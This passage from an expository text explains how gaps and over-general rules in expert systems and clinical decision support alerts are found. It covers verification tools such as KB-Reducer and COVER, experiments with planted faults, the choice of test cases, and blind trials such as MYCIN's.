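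Several organisations made a similar mistake with timolol, a beta-blocker. Doctors give beta-blockers to many heart patients, but timolol also comes as eye drops for glaucoma. These organisations had alerts that recommended a beta-blocker for certain heart patients, and the alerts did not appear if the patient was using the eye drops. Wright and colleagues mention no new product in this case, so the gap was probably there from the beginning and caused a failure only when one of these heart patients used the drops for glaucoma.

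A system can also fail when its rule and codes are correct but the patient's record is incomplete. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes an alert meant to ensure that people without a spleen received the vaccinations they needed. The alert depended on a list of each patient's medical problems, but the list omitted the removal of the spleen for 71 percent of the patients whose records mentioned it.

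| Alert | What went wrong | Kind of problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone | The rule used an old drug code | Coding error | Missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions by accident | Editing error | Missing alerts |
| Reminders for a baby boy | An upgrade changed how the software worked | Software error | False alerts |
| Antiplatelet treatment | An outside service misclassified drugs | Data error | False alerts |
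| Vaccination after spleen removal | The problem list was incomplete | Data error | Missing alerts |
| Help to stop smoking | The rule counted a spray for dry eyes | Over-general rule | Missing alerts |
| Beta-blocker for heart patients | The rule counted eye drops | Over-general rule | Missing alerts |
| Two anticoagulants | The rule ignored drugs taken by different routes | Over-general rule | Missing alerts |

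The distinction is not always this clear. Prictor analyses a hypothetical case based loosely on a real one in the United States. A database divides certain blood pressure drugs into alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects. An engineer wrongly assumes that drugs with both effects also appear in the first two groups. The system therefore recommends a beta-blocker to a patient who is already taking a drug with both effects, a clinician follows the advice, and the patient dies of an overdose. The gap was in the engineer's knowledge of the database rather than in medical knowledge, since a specialist would approve the rule if it were written in plain English.

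The distinction affects how to prevent the next failure. Better communication about code changes would have kept the amiodarone alert working, but it would not have helped anyone notice that timolol eye drops are no substitute for a heart patient's beta-blocker.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across different organisations and record systems. The recurring problems included changes to codes, software upgrades, difficulties moving rules between computer systems, and mistakes in conceiving or building the rules. Most gaps in medical knowledge would fall into the last group, along with some ordinary programming mistakes.

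### How common these failures are

The 2016 paper also included a survey of chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's information technology. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organisation had had at least one such malfunction, and about two thirds said malfunctions occurred at least once a year. None was totally confident that their organisation could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users.

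The 93 percent figure is too weak to confirm that such errors are frequent, though Prictor cites it as confirmation. Wright and colleagues sent the survey to a professional mailing list and warned that the sample was not representative. People who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, respondents could report only malfunctions that someone had noticed, and user complaints, the most common way of noticing them, work badly for missing alerts.

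The survey also provides little evidence about knowledge gaps, because missing medical knowledge was not among the causes it listed. Those causes were upgrades, changes to codes or data fields, rules accidentally turned on or off, and database or other system malfunctions.

Case reports prove that such gaps occur in working systems and show how the gaps cause failures, but nobody can use them to calculate how often a typical rule fails. Researchers write case reports because something has gone wrong, and the 2022 series of nine cases does not count the rules that worked or the patients those rules covered.

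The review of all 201 alerts in Boston avoided some of this selection, but it could detect only changes over time. A rule that had been wrong since its first day, as the timolol rules probably were, might produce a steady graph.

*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (2023) covers one system's alerts over 22 months. The pharmacy team judged 56.0 percent of the critical alerts and 75.8 percent of the noncritical ones irrelevant. The most common reason was poor system performance, including rules that needed refining as more data became available. Some of those rules were probably too general. These percentages cover only alerts that appeared. To count the alerts that should have appeared but didn't, someone would have to examine the records of patients for whom the system displayed nothing.

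## Checking a knowledge base for gaps without running it

Developers can use a program to examine the rules and find some gaps before the system is put to use. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece calls a knowledge base deficient if it fails to draw a conclusion that it should draw from some permitted set of inputs. A set of inputs is permitted unless experts have declared that it cannot occur.

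The word "should" is a problem for a checking program, because the rules do not contain the right answer to compare with. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, used a narrower definition, under which a knowledge base is deficient if some permitted set of inputs leads to no final conclusion. A program can check that, but the narrower definition leaves out cases where the conclusion is wrong. Rows E and F of the pump monitor example, where the monitor wrongly advises "continue", are deficient under the first definition but not under the second.

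Deficiency is one of four anomalies that these checking programs look for. The others are redundancy (a rule that makes no difference to any final conclusion), conflict (permitted inputs that lead to incompatible conclusions) and circularity (a chain of rules that leads back to its own start). An anomaly can be a sign of a fault, but an engineer has to decide whether there is one.

### A table check by hand

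A table check goes through every combination of findings and lists those that lead to no action. In the pump monitor, these are rows B, C and D.

An expert then has to decide which of the three gaps need a rule. Suppose the plant had only one pipe, the one with the valve. Closing the valve would stop the water, so row D (hot pump, normal flow, valve closed) would be impossible. If an engineer declared it impossible, the check would report two gaps instead of three.

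But the monitor works from sensor readings. If the switch that reports the valve's position sticks at "closed", the monitor can receive this combination, and it will give no advice about a hot pump. Declaring a combination impossible therefore assumes both that the physics is right and that the sensors work. A rule that treats row D as a sign of a broken sensor would be safer.

The check misses both the over-general Rule 3 and the leaking seal. It is also easy to defeat, because adding the default of "continue" described earlier would make it report no gaps while making the monitor's advice worse.

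### ONCOCIN's rule checker

In 1982, Suwa and colleagues wrote a program for ONCOCIN that carried out this kind of check automatically. Preece writes that it is generally believed to be the first verification tool for knowledge-based systems. The program built a separate table for each thing the rules could conclude in a given context, such as the dose of one drug in one chemotherapy. Each table had a row for each rule and a column for each finding, with a dash where the rule did not mention that finding.

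A table with *p* findings that can each take *v* values has *v*^*p* combinations to check. This was practical for ONCOCIN because its designers had already divided the rules into small contexts. Other systems are harder to divide. Preece and his colleagues had two knowledge bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules drew conclusions about the same item, so sorting the rules by conclusion would still leave most of each knowledge base in one table.

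The program also did not follow chains of rules. For the pump monitor, it would build two tables. The table for the action would treat "blockage" as another column, next to temperature and valve position, and the program would report three missing combinations, which correspond to rows B, C and D. In the table for blockage, only one of the four combinations of temperature and flow has a rule, so the program would report the other three as missing. One, a hot pump with normal flow, repeats the gap in rows C and D. The other two concern cool pumps, for which Rule 3 supplies an action whether or not anyone has considered a blockage. An engineer could sort out six reports in a minute or two, but a large system might produce hundreds.

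### Lockheed's CHECK and EVA

Engineers at Lockheed extended this work in the mid-1980s with a program called CHECK. One of its checks looks for possible values that no rule mentions. If a size can be small, medium or large and the rules mention only small and large, CHECK reports "medium". The engineers originally described this as a search for missing rules, but Preece and colleagues point out that it looks for missing values.

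Looking for values that no rule mentions is a much weaker check than a full table, but it takes little work and can be useful. In the pump monitor, no rule mentions a closed valve or a normal flow. Each of the three rows that no rule covers has at least one of those values, since the valve is closed in B and D and the flow is normal in C and D.

It fails when every value appears somewhere but some combinations do not. Consider a different and rather badly written pump monitor:

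- If the pump is hot and the flow is low, then shut down.
- If the pump is cool and the flow is normal, then continue.
- If the flow is low and the valve is closed, then open the valve.
- If the flow is normal and the valve is open, then continue.

These rules include both values of each of the three findings (hot or cool pump, normal or low flow, open or closed valve), so a search for missing values finds no gaps. But no rule applies to a hot pump with normal flow and a closed valve, or to a cool pump with low flow and an open valve.

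Lockheed's next project, EVA, was far more ambitious. It translated rules from several commercial languages into a common logical form and used a theorem prover to look for redundancy and conflict along whole chains of rules. Users could add declarations, for example that two conclusions were incompatible. The only check for gaps that the published papers on EVA explicitly described was a search for missing values, and their examples were small. The project ended in 1993. Preece reports that nobody inside or outside Lockheed was using EVA by then, largely because it was written in Prolog and was hard to move to other computers.

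### KB-Reducer and its labels

Allen Ginsberg developed KB-Reducer at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987. For each conclusion, it calculated a label listing the smallest sets of findings that lead to that conclusion. KB-Reducer did not look for missing rules, but its labels let it handle chains of rules, which a search for gaps must also do.

The program worked through the rules level by level. In the original pump monitor, Rules 1 and 3 are at level 0 because their conditions contain only findings. Rule 2 is at level 1 because it depends on Rule 1's conclusion, "blockage". When the program reaches Rule 2, it replaces "blockage" with the label it has already calculated.

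| Level | Rule | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rule 1 | blockage | hot, low flow |
| 0 | Rule 3 | continue | cool |
| 1 | Rule 2 | shut down | hot, low flow, valve open |

The last line connects the temperature directly to the shutdown, so a reader no longer has to follow the chain. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, the label lists each set of findings as an alternative.

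Labels also reveal conflicts. Suppose an engineer declares that the monitor must never recommend two actions at once and then adds Rule 4, "if the flow is low, then investigate the flow". The rule's label is "low flow". The label for "shut down" includes this condition, so every case that leads to a shutdown also leads to an investigation, and KB-Reducer reports a contradiction. "Low flow" and "cool" can occur together, so it also reports a possible contradiction with "continue". Earlier, the effect of Rule 4 depended on its position in the list, but KB-Reducer assumes that every rule whose conditions hold will fire, so it would report both conflicts wherever the engineer put the rule.

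The running time depends on how many sets of findings the program has to generate. In the worst case, each finding can be present, absent or unmentioned, which gives 3^*n* sets for *n* findings. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished between all those combinations. Checking one knowledge base of 570 rules took 10 hours of processor time and produced 35,000 sets, about one a second.

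Experience at Boeing, which developed later versions of KB-Reducer with him, supports his argument. Preece reports that Boeing had analysed seven of its systems with the third version and found a variety of faults, and that none of the systems came near the worst case. The program still took a great deal of computing to run, and its developers wanted a way to check a knowledge base in stages. AT&T, where the work began, never used KB-Reducer in its own operations.

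### COVER and its two shortcuts

COVER combined the two lines of work. Preece developed the first version in Britain and later ones at Concordia University in Montreal, with funding from Bell Canada. Like KB-Reducer, the program calculates which sets of findings lead to each final conclusion. It then looks for combinations of findings that fit none of these sets, using two shortcuts to avoid generating every combination.

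The first shortcut is to combine findings only if the existing rules connect them. The second is to try small combinations before large ones. If COVER finds that a small combination is missing, it doesn't generate larger ones that contain it.

| Knowledge base | Findings and values | Combinations in a full table | Combinations COVER generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 rules | 16 findings, 6 values each | 2.8 trillion | 168,000 |
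| 144 rules | 49 findings, 3 values each | 2.4 × 10^23 | 11,000 |

At a million combinations a second, going through the full table would take about a month for the first knowledge base and over seven billion years for the second.

Preece and colleagues concede that COVER may overlook a missing rule if no existing rule connects the findings that the missing rule would use. This is more convincing than their claim elsewhere that the shortcuts never lose a missing case. The badly written monitor with four rules shows how COVER can miss a gap. Its rules connect temperature with flow, and flow with the valve, but never all three, so COVER would test only the pairs. The monitor has no advice for a hot pump with normal flow and a closed valve. COVER would still pass "hot with normal flow", because an open valve would complete the fourth rule, and "normal flow with a closed valve", because a cool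 pump would complete the second. It would never test all three findings together, so it would miss a gap that is easy to see in a table of eight rows.

This weakness matters because an engineer who has never considered two findings together is unlikely to have written a rule that connects them, so COVER is least likely to check the combinations that the engineer has overlooked. If the program instead assumes that any findings may be relevant to one another, it reports many combinations that mean nothing to an expert.

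The second shortcut makes the reports shorter but sometimes too broad. Preece and colleagues give an example with three rules about members of a university:

- If someone is enrolled and has no degree, they are an undergraduate.
- If someone has a degree and is not enrolled, they are staff.
- If someone has a degree and teaches, they are a professor.

COVER reports "does not teach" as a missing case because no rule includes it. This is easier to read than a list of every combination in which someone does not teach. But the rules do cover two of the four such combinations, classifying an enrolled person without a degree as an undergraduate and a person with a degree who is not enrolled as staff, so the expert has to work out where the real gap lies. Preece and colleagues defend this as a choice between asking experts to add conditions to short reports and asking them to remove conditions from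 long ones.

If a knowledge base is too complex to check even with the shortcuts, a user can limit the size of the combinations that COVER generates. The check is then faster but misses gaps that only larger combinations would reveal.

### Indirect signs of missing knowledge

A check for one anomaly can sometimes expose a different problem. Preece and colleagues note that a redundant rule may be a symptom of missing knowledge in another rule. Suppose the pump monitor contains these two:

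- If the pump is cool, then continue.
- If the pump is cool and the flow is normal, then continue.

A checker reports the second rule as redundant because the first already covers every case to which it applies. An engineer might delete the second rule, but the real fault may be that the first lacks a condition, since the longer rule suggests that someone once thought the flow mattered. If the engineer deletes the first rule instead, the monitor stops giving bad advice in rows E and F. A redundancy check can thus lead an engineer to an over-general rule, but only if another rule happens to preserve the missing condition.

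Another quick check looks for inputs that no rule uses. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, treat an unused input as a simple kind of deficiency. If an engineer fitted a leak sensor to the pump and added "seal leaking" to the list of inputs, the check would report that no rule used it, and the engineer would know that Rule 3 needed attention. The check could not find this gap earlier, because "seal leaking" would not yet be on the list.

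### What the checkers found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on several systems that other people had built for real tasks. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies in four of them. A system's size here is the number of rules and similar items it contains.

| System | Task | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
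| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults, for NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care in Britain | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults, for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All 33 deficiencies were in two of the systems, and the largest system, DMS1, had none. DMS1 may still be incomplete for its task, because a case counts as covered even if the rule that applies to it gives a wrong answer.

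Only some of these anomalies were faults, partly because programmers often rely on the order in which an engine tries the rules. They may deliberately put a general rule after a specific one as a default, and the checker then reports a harmless redundancy. But Preece says that COVER revealed genuine and potentially serious faults in every system it was used on.

The simplest checks found the largest share of those faults. These are COVER's integrity checks, which look for faults such as a condition that no input or rule can satisfy, or a conclusion that nothing uses because it is misspelt. Their running time is proportional to the number of rules, and they might take a few minutes on a workstation of the period. Comparing rules in pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number. The full search for missing rules has to follow chains of rules, so its running time can grow exponentially,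 and it often took several hours. Preece and colleagues therefore suggested running the integrity checks after every few changes and the full search only after major ones.

Correcting the simple problems first also helps. If two rules in the middle of many chains contradict each other, the full search reports a conflict in each of those chains, and the engineer may read dozens of reports about one mistake.

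### Experiments with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults a real system contains, so results like these cannot show how many a checker missed. Some researchers therefore tested checkers on systems with planted faults. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, used a 207-rule system that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. People experienced in building such systems planted 77 faults in three copies of it. The researchers compared a completeness checker, a consistency checker and a method that ran test cases.

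| Planted fault | Number | Found by the completeness checker | Found by at least one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Missing conclusion | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong object | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong value of an attribute | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Editing mistake | 7 | 0 | 4 |
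| Total | 77 | 26 | 55 |

The completeness checker found five of the six deleted rules, and the other two methods found none. It was almost useless for finding faulty conditions within rules, including cases where deleting a condition had made a rule too general.

The checker was very simple. It recorded whether each attribute served as an input, an output or an intermediate step, and compared this with its intended role, without searching through combinations. For example, if someone deletes the only rule that produces an intermediate result, the system still needs that result but never obtains it. The program ran in less than a second, but the researchers needed about four hours per copy to trace its reports back to the faults.

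Two features of the experiment probably made the checker look better than it would in practice. The researchers took the correct roles from the original, working version of the system, whereas a development team would have to get them from experts. Also, a deleted rule leaves traces, because the other rules were written to work with it. When a rule is missing because nobody thought of it, there may be no such traces for a checker to find.

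The company SAIC ran an experiment to measure how much checking tools help people find faults. Groups of developers and specialists looked for faults planted in two systems from the nuclear power industry. Preece reports that the groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as those who only read the rules, took 18 percent less time, and raised half as many false alarms. Groups using an improved version of COVER found 59 percent of the faults, and groups given the simulated output of a better tool that did not yet exist found 69 percent.

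In a less encouraging study at the University of Minnesota, a checker found only between 19 and 38 percent of the planted faults, depending on the stage of development at which the fault was supposed to have arisen. But that checker could only compare rules in pairs, and the system had only 41 rules, few enough for people to test it exhaustively by hand. Together, the experiments support using a checker, but they cover too few systems to estimate what share of the gaps in a new one it would find.

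Preece notes that all these programs are limited to inspecting the existing knowledge base and have no access to knowledge about the real world. Experts can supply a little of that knowledge by declaring which combinations are impossible and which conclusions are incompatible, but only those they think of and can express in terms the system already has.

### Decision tables and solvers

Many current rule engines let people write rules directly as decision tables, with a row for each rule and a column for each input. The check for empty combinations is then a natural feature of the editor. Such tables often contain numbers, which raises a problem that yes/no findings do not have. Suppose the pump monitor now reads the temperature in degrees and the flow in litres a minute:

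| Temperature | Flow | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| below 70 | 20 or more | continue |
| below 70 | below 20 | investigate the low flow |
| above 70 | 20 or more | look for the source of the heat |
| above 70 | below 20 | shut down |

The table has no row for a temperature of exactly 70 degrees, which is easy to miss. A thermometer that shows whole degrees could give that reading every day. A program can find the gap without trying every possible number, because the advice can change only at 70 degrees and at 20 litres. It needs to check only one value below each limit, one exactly on it and one above it. That gives nine combinations, and the three at 70 degrees have no advice.

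For rules that do not fit neatly into a table, developers can use a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions or proves that none exist. To find a gap, they have it search for permitted inputs for which no rule produces an action. For the original pump monitor, that means a hot pump with either a normal flow or a closed valve. The solver might return row C first. The developer excludes that row and runs the search again. After rows B and D have been found and excluded in the same way, the solver proves that no others exist, so the list of silent combinations is complete.

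A solver doesn't have to generate combinations one by one. For instance, since Rule 3 applies to every cool pump, the solver can discard all four of those rows in one step. It therefore avoids much of the work that COVER's shortcuts were meant to save, without assuming that unconnected findings are irrelevant to one another. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, so it may not finish on a large set of highly interdependent rules.

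The developer can also use a solver to look for any case that breaks a stated requirement, such as never advising "continue" while the flow is low.

### Asking a language model for missing rules

The checkers described above cannot suggest a missing concept, but a language model could, because its training text includes a great deal about pumps, drugs and other subjects that is not in the knowledge base. If asked what the three pump rules omit, it might well list leaking seals, worn impellers and air in the intake.

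Such a suggestion is only a starting point, because the model has no information about this pump beyond what somebody gives it. It may propose a rule that is wrong, irrelevant or already in the knowledge base in different words. A solver or a program like KB-Reducer could test whether the proposed rule conflicts with the existing ones. An expert would still have to decide whether the rule is true, because a false rule may be consistent with all the others.

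The experiments with planted faults all predate these models, but a similar design could test how well the method works. Researchers could delete rules from a working system and measure how many the model restores, how many false rules it proposes for each correct one, and how long the experts need to tell them apart. They would need a system whose rules had not been published. Otherwise, the model might restore a deleted rule because it was in the training text, and the result would reveal little about the model's ability to find knowledge that nobody had written down.

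## Choosing test cases that can expose a gap

Developers can also look for gaps by running the system on test cases and judging its answers, but what they find depends on the cases they choose. Suppose someone tests the original pump monitor twice. In the first test, the pump is hot, the flow is low and the valve is open, so Rules 1 and 2 fire and the monitor advises shutting down. In the second, the pump is cool, the flow is normal and the valve is open, so Rule 3 fires and the monitor advises continuing.

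An engineer would approve both answers. The two tests also fire all three rules, so rule coverage, the share of rules that fire at least once during testing, is 100 percent. But the monitor handles five of the eight combinations of findings badly and has no rule for leaking seals. A third test, with a cool pump, normal flow and a closed valve, also passes. The tests now include both values of every finding and still reveal no gap.

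Tests derived from the rules exercise knowledge already in the system, so a tester usually needs cases from another source to expose a gap. The table compares the main sources by the kinds of gap they can reveal if someone recognises that the system's answer is wrong.

| Source of cases | Missing rule | Over-general rule | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past or random cases from actual use | if the situation is common | if the situation is common | if the record shows how the case turned out |
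| Requirements | if a requirement covers the situation | if a requirement covers the exception | if a requirement mentions the concept |
| Rules and chains of rules | rarely | by luck | no |
| Combinations of two or three findings | if it depends on few findings | if it depends on few findings | no |
| Small changes to a known case | near that case | near that case | no |
| Causal model or simulator | for the parts it describes | for the parts it describes | if the model includes the concept |
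| Experts who did not build the system | if they think of the situation | if they think of the exception | if they think of the concept |

### Covering every rule and every path

In *Testing Expert Systems*, Chang and Stachowitz, who worked on Lockheed's EVA checking tools, describe how to generate tests that fire every rule. The method is to work out which rules can follow which, select enough chains of rules to include every rule, and look for inputs that satisfy all the conditions along each chain. In one example, eight rules mark a quiz and turn the score into a grade. Four imaginary students, scoring 50, 75, 80 and 100 percent, are enough to fire all eight.

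All four students answer every question. The rules compare a student's list of answers with the correct list, one item at a time, and finish when both lists are empty. If a student's list is one answer short, it runs out first, no rule applies and the student gets no grade. The four tests miss this gap because the method searches for inputs that the existing rules can process.

Rule coverage is still useful for finding rules that cannot fire. A tester who tried to make each rule fire would probably have noticed at once that the Boston hospital's alert about lead tests had stopped working.

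Firing each rule once can miss faults in how the rules act together. A stricter approach tests every path, meaning every set of rules that leads from findings to a conclusion. Preece cites an estimate of about 900 paths for MYCIN, based on an average of 5.5 branches at each step and a search four steps deep (5.5^4). For parts of ONCOCIN, the minimum number of paths grew from 30 with 4 rules to 8,163 with 29. But *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems* (Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan, 1996) reports only 516 paths among 512 simplified rules in a program that solved a puzzle about hidden balls. The number evidently depends on how the rules connect and what counts as a path.

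Testing every path can still miss a fault, because two cases can follow the same path and only one of them get a wrong answer. A cool pump with normal flow and a cool pump with low flow both follow the path containing only Rule 3, but "continue" is right only for the first. Path testing can also miss a missing rule, because that rule is not on any path. In the experiment with the satellite battery monitor, the method that ran test cases found none of the six deleted rules.

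### Cases from actual use

Real cases include the effects of things that nobody recorded as findings. Suppose the plant's log shows that one day the pump was cool, the flow was normal and the valve was open, but the floor flooded that evening. The monitor's advice for that day is "continue". Anyone who compares this advice with the log can see that something is missing. A program that generated random values for the three findings could produce the same readings but not the flood.

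Preece mentions telecommunications as a field where logs supply plenty of past cases. In other fields, past cases may be scarce and may not include hard or unusual problems. Random sampling can also miss unusual problems. If cool pumps with low flow make up one case in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 99 percent chance of containing none.

Common cases can also make a poor system look good. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the example of a system that predicts bankruptcies. Only about 2 to 5 percent of American companies went bankrupt in a year, so a system could classify about 95 percent of companies correctly without identifying a single bankruptcy.

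A tester can include more bankrupt companies, but then the overall score won't match how often the system is right in use. Suppose it recognises 60 out of 100 bankrupt companies and 95 out of 100 healthy ones, so it is right in 77.5 percent of the tests. If 4 percent of real companies go bankrupt, it will be right about 93.6 percent of the time in use, while missing 40 percent of bankruptcies. Separate scores for the two groups are more informative than either overall score.

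Past outcomes can also mislead testers. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a bank that stops supporting a company because an expert predicts trouble. If the company then gets into trouble, the bank's decision may have contributed, so the outcome does not prove that the expert was right.

### Cases from the requirements

Preece describes a way to choose test cases using both the requirements and the rules. A tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the requirements treat alike, divides them again into groups that the rules treat alike, and tests at least one case from each overlap. For example, Rule 3 treats all cool pumps alike. If one requirement is to investigate whenever flow is low, the tester separates cool pumps with low flow from those with normal flow. Testing a cool pump with low flow then exposes the gap in Rule 3.

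One correct answer does not guarantee that the system handles the rest of the group correctly. Preece notes that finding groups with such a guarantee would be as hard as proving the whole program correct. The method also depends on what people wrote in the requirements, so if they left out seals, it will not produce a test with a leaking seal.

Miller proposed a way to choose test cases without a complete specification. According to Preece, it begins with interviews in which experts list actions that could cause harm, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock when some of the crew may not be wearing spacesuits. If asked when it would be most dangerous to keep a pump running, an engineer might well mention a leaking seal. Testers first look for faults that could lead to the actions the experts listed, then test the system's essential functions, its handling of faulty input and its less important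 features.

### Combinations of two or three findings

An expert cannot judge all 34 million combinations of 25 yes/no findings, but many gaps depend on only two or three findings. A tester can choose cases so that every possible pair of values occurs together at least once. For the pump monitor, four cases are enough:

- Row A: hot, low flow, valve open.
- Row D: hot, normal flow, valve closed.
- Row F: cool, low flow, valve closed.
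- Row G: cool, normal flow, valve open.

Row D exposes a missing rule, and row F exposes the over-general Rule 3. Any set of cases that covers all the pairs would expose both faults, because it must include a hot pump with normal flow and a cool pump with low flow, and the monitor goes wrong in both situations whatever the position of the valve. But these four cases miss the gap in row B, which depends on all three findings: a hot pump, low flow and a closed valve.

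With 25 yes/no findings, eight carefully chosen cases can cover every combination of values for any two findings, and a few dozen can do the same for any three. An expert could probably judge them all in a day. Some cases may be impossible, and an exception that depends on five findings may still go undetected. The method also cannot vary a factor that the system has no finding for.

### Small changes and stated limits

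O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest sensitivity analysis when few past cases are available. The tester starts with a case in which an expert accepts the system's answer, changes one finding at a time, and asks the expert whether each new answer makes sense.

Row A is a good starting point because the monitor correctly advises shutting down. If the tester closes the valve, or if the flow returns to normal instead, the advice disappears. If the pump cools down while the flow stays low, the advice changes to "continue". Each of these three small changes exposes a gap. In a large system, however, changes to a few known cases will cover only a small part of what the system may encounter.

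Chang and Stachowitz also recommend cases that barely satisfy or barely violate a stated limit. In one example, a five-gallon container is full of water and a two-gallon container is empty. The test is to pour two gallons into the smaller container and then pour in two more. The rule for pouring required only that the amount be more than zero, so the system accepted the second pour, which would have made the container overflow. The test exposed the over-general rule because the two-gallon limit came from a description of the containers, not from the rule.

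### Simulated faults and outside experts

A simulator can start from a fault and calculate the readings it would produce. If it simulates a worn impeller, the pump stays cool while the flow falls, and the monitor's advice to "continue" is clearly wrong. The tester chose the fault, so they already know the right diagnosis. In Pearce's comparison of satellite diagnosis systems, simulated failures exposed weaknesses in the handwritten rules.

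Simulation is especially useful for systems that control something over time, such as traffic signals, because testers may not be allowed to experiment on the real thing. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a simulator is an imperfect model, so performing well in simulation does not guarantee performing well in reality. If the same engineers forget the seal in both the simulator and the rules, the tests will pass despite the gap.

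Experts who did not build the system may think of something its developers forgot. They can also be more objective, since developers may be tempted to choose cases that suit the system's known strengths. But if the form for submitting cases has boxes only for temperature, flow and valve position, the experts have nowhere to mention the seal. It would be better to ask them to describe difficult pumps in their own words and then try to enter the descriptions into the system. If an important fact will not fit, the testers have found a missing concept before running the test.

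### A reduced test set judged blind

*A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002) presents a procedure that first reduces the possible inputs to a manageable number of test cases. A panel of experts then judges the answers to these cases without knowing who or what produced them.

A program first works out which findings can affect each conclusion. For each numerical finding, it collects the limits that appear in the rules, such as a temperature of 70 degrees, and chooses a value at, below and above each limit. The values below and above differ from the limit by half the smallest difference between any two limits for that finding. The program then combines the chosen values, runs the system on the combinations, and drops cases that test nothing new.

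The selection still depends heavily on the existing rules. If Davis's mononucleosis rule, with its age limits of 17 and 21, were the only rule that mentioned age, the program would choose ages of 15, 17, 19, 21 and 23. It would not choose 16 years and 11 months, because the rule does not distinguish that patient from a 15-year-old, although a doctor would.

The program also assigns the normal value to any finding that cannot affect the conclusion under test. Suppose an engineer adds a leak sensor to the pump but no rule uses it. The sensor would then show no leak in every test case, so the tests could not reveal that the monitor ignores leaks.

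Knauf and colleagues tested the selection method on the Ornithologist, a system with 71 rules that identified 65 kinds of bird from up to 14 inputs. The inputs allowed about 35 billion combinations. The method reduced these to 317 cases that led to a conclusion and 1,063 that did not. The researchers planted 36 errors, and the 317 cases exposed 26 of them. Minor adjustments to the method would have exposed another nine. Only the 1,063 cases with no conclusion could expose the last error, so the researchers decided to add them, for a total of 1,380.

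A missing rule often leaves a case without a conclusion, so testers who discard all such cases lose the best evidence of missing rules.

No bird expert took part in the trial. The researchers treated the original system's answers as correct, so they could detect only differences between the original and the altered version. If the original lacked a rule for a sixty-sixth bird, both versions would have failed to identify it, and the test would not have revealed the gap.

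In the full procedure, the system and each expert on the panel solve the cases, and any of them may answer "unknown". The answers are then mixed together with the names removed. Each expert rates all of them, including their own, as correct or incorrect, and says whether they are sure.

The procedure gives more weight to experts who seem competent on the case. Three factors count equally: how confident the expert is, whether the expert stands by the answer on seeing it again, and how colleagues rate it.

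This weighting can work against the one expert who recognises a rare problem. Suppose three confident experts consider a cool pump with low flow. Two agree with the monitor that the pump should keep running, the third wants to investigate, and all three stand by their answers. Both colleagues reject the third expert's answer, so it gets a competence score of 0.67. The other two answers each have the support of one colleague and get 0.83. The monitor's wrong advice then receives a rating of (0.83 + 0.83) / (0.83 + 0.83 + 0.67), or about 0.71, compared with 0.67 for a simple average. People looking for gaps should therefore read the dissenting answers as well as the final rating.

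Knauf and colleagues estimated that a full trial of the bird system would cost about $25,800 if they could cut the 1,380 cases to 345. Each of three experts would spend five minutes solving each case and one minute rating each of the four answers to it. With breaks, this came to six weeks of expert time in total.

### Who decides the right answer

The best-known blind trial of an expert system compared MYCIN with doctors in 1979. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe how ten prescribers, one of which was MYCIN, each recommended treatment for the same ten cases. Eight evaluators then rated each of the 100 recommendations as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty.

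The trial supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists in cases like these. But even MYCIN, which had the highest of these scores, received unfavourable ratings more than a third of the time. If the researchers had treated one doctor's prescriptions as the correct answers, MYCIN's score could have depended heavily on which doctor they picked.

Ten cases reveal very little about rare situations. All ten patients had meningitis, so the trial could not have exposed MYCIN's dangerous advice about cholera. A situation that affects one patient in 100 will be missing from a random sample of ten patients about 90 percent of the time. Even ten correct answers would not have ruled out frequent failures, since a system that fails in a quarter of cases has nearly a 6 percent chance of getting all ten right.

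When the system and an expert disagree, the system is not always wrong. A co-author of the 1993 survey helped to develop a system for selecting staff, and found that in several test cases the original expert had missed or misinterpreted something. In a trial of a program for auditors, many changed their judgement after seeing the program's answer, perhaps because they noticed their own mistakes or because they trusted the program too much.

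Some agreement also occurs by chance. In a worked example by O'Keefe and O'Leary, an expert and a system sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 65 percent of them. Given how often each uses each category, they would agree on about 49 percent by chance. The improvement over chance is only about a third of what was possible, and with so few cases it is not statistically significant.

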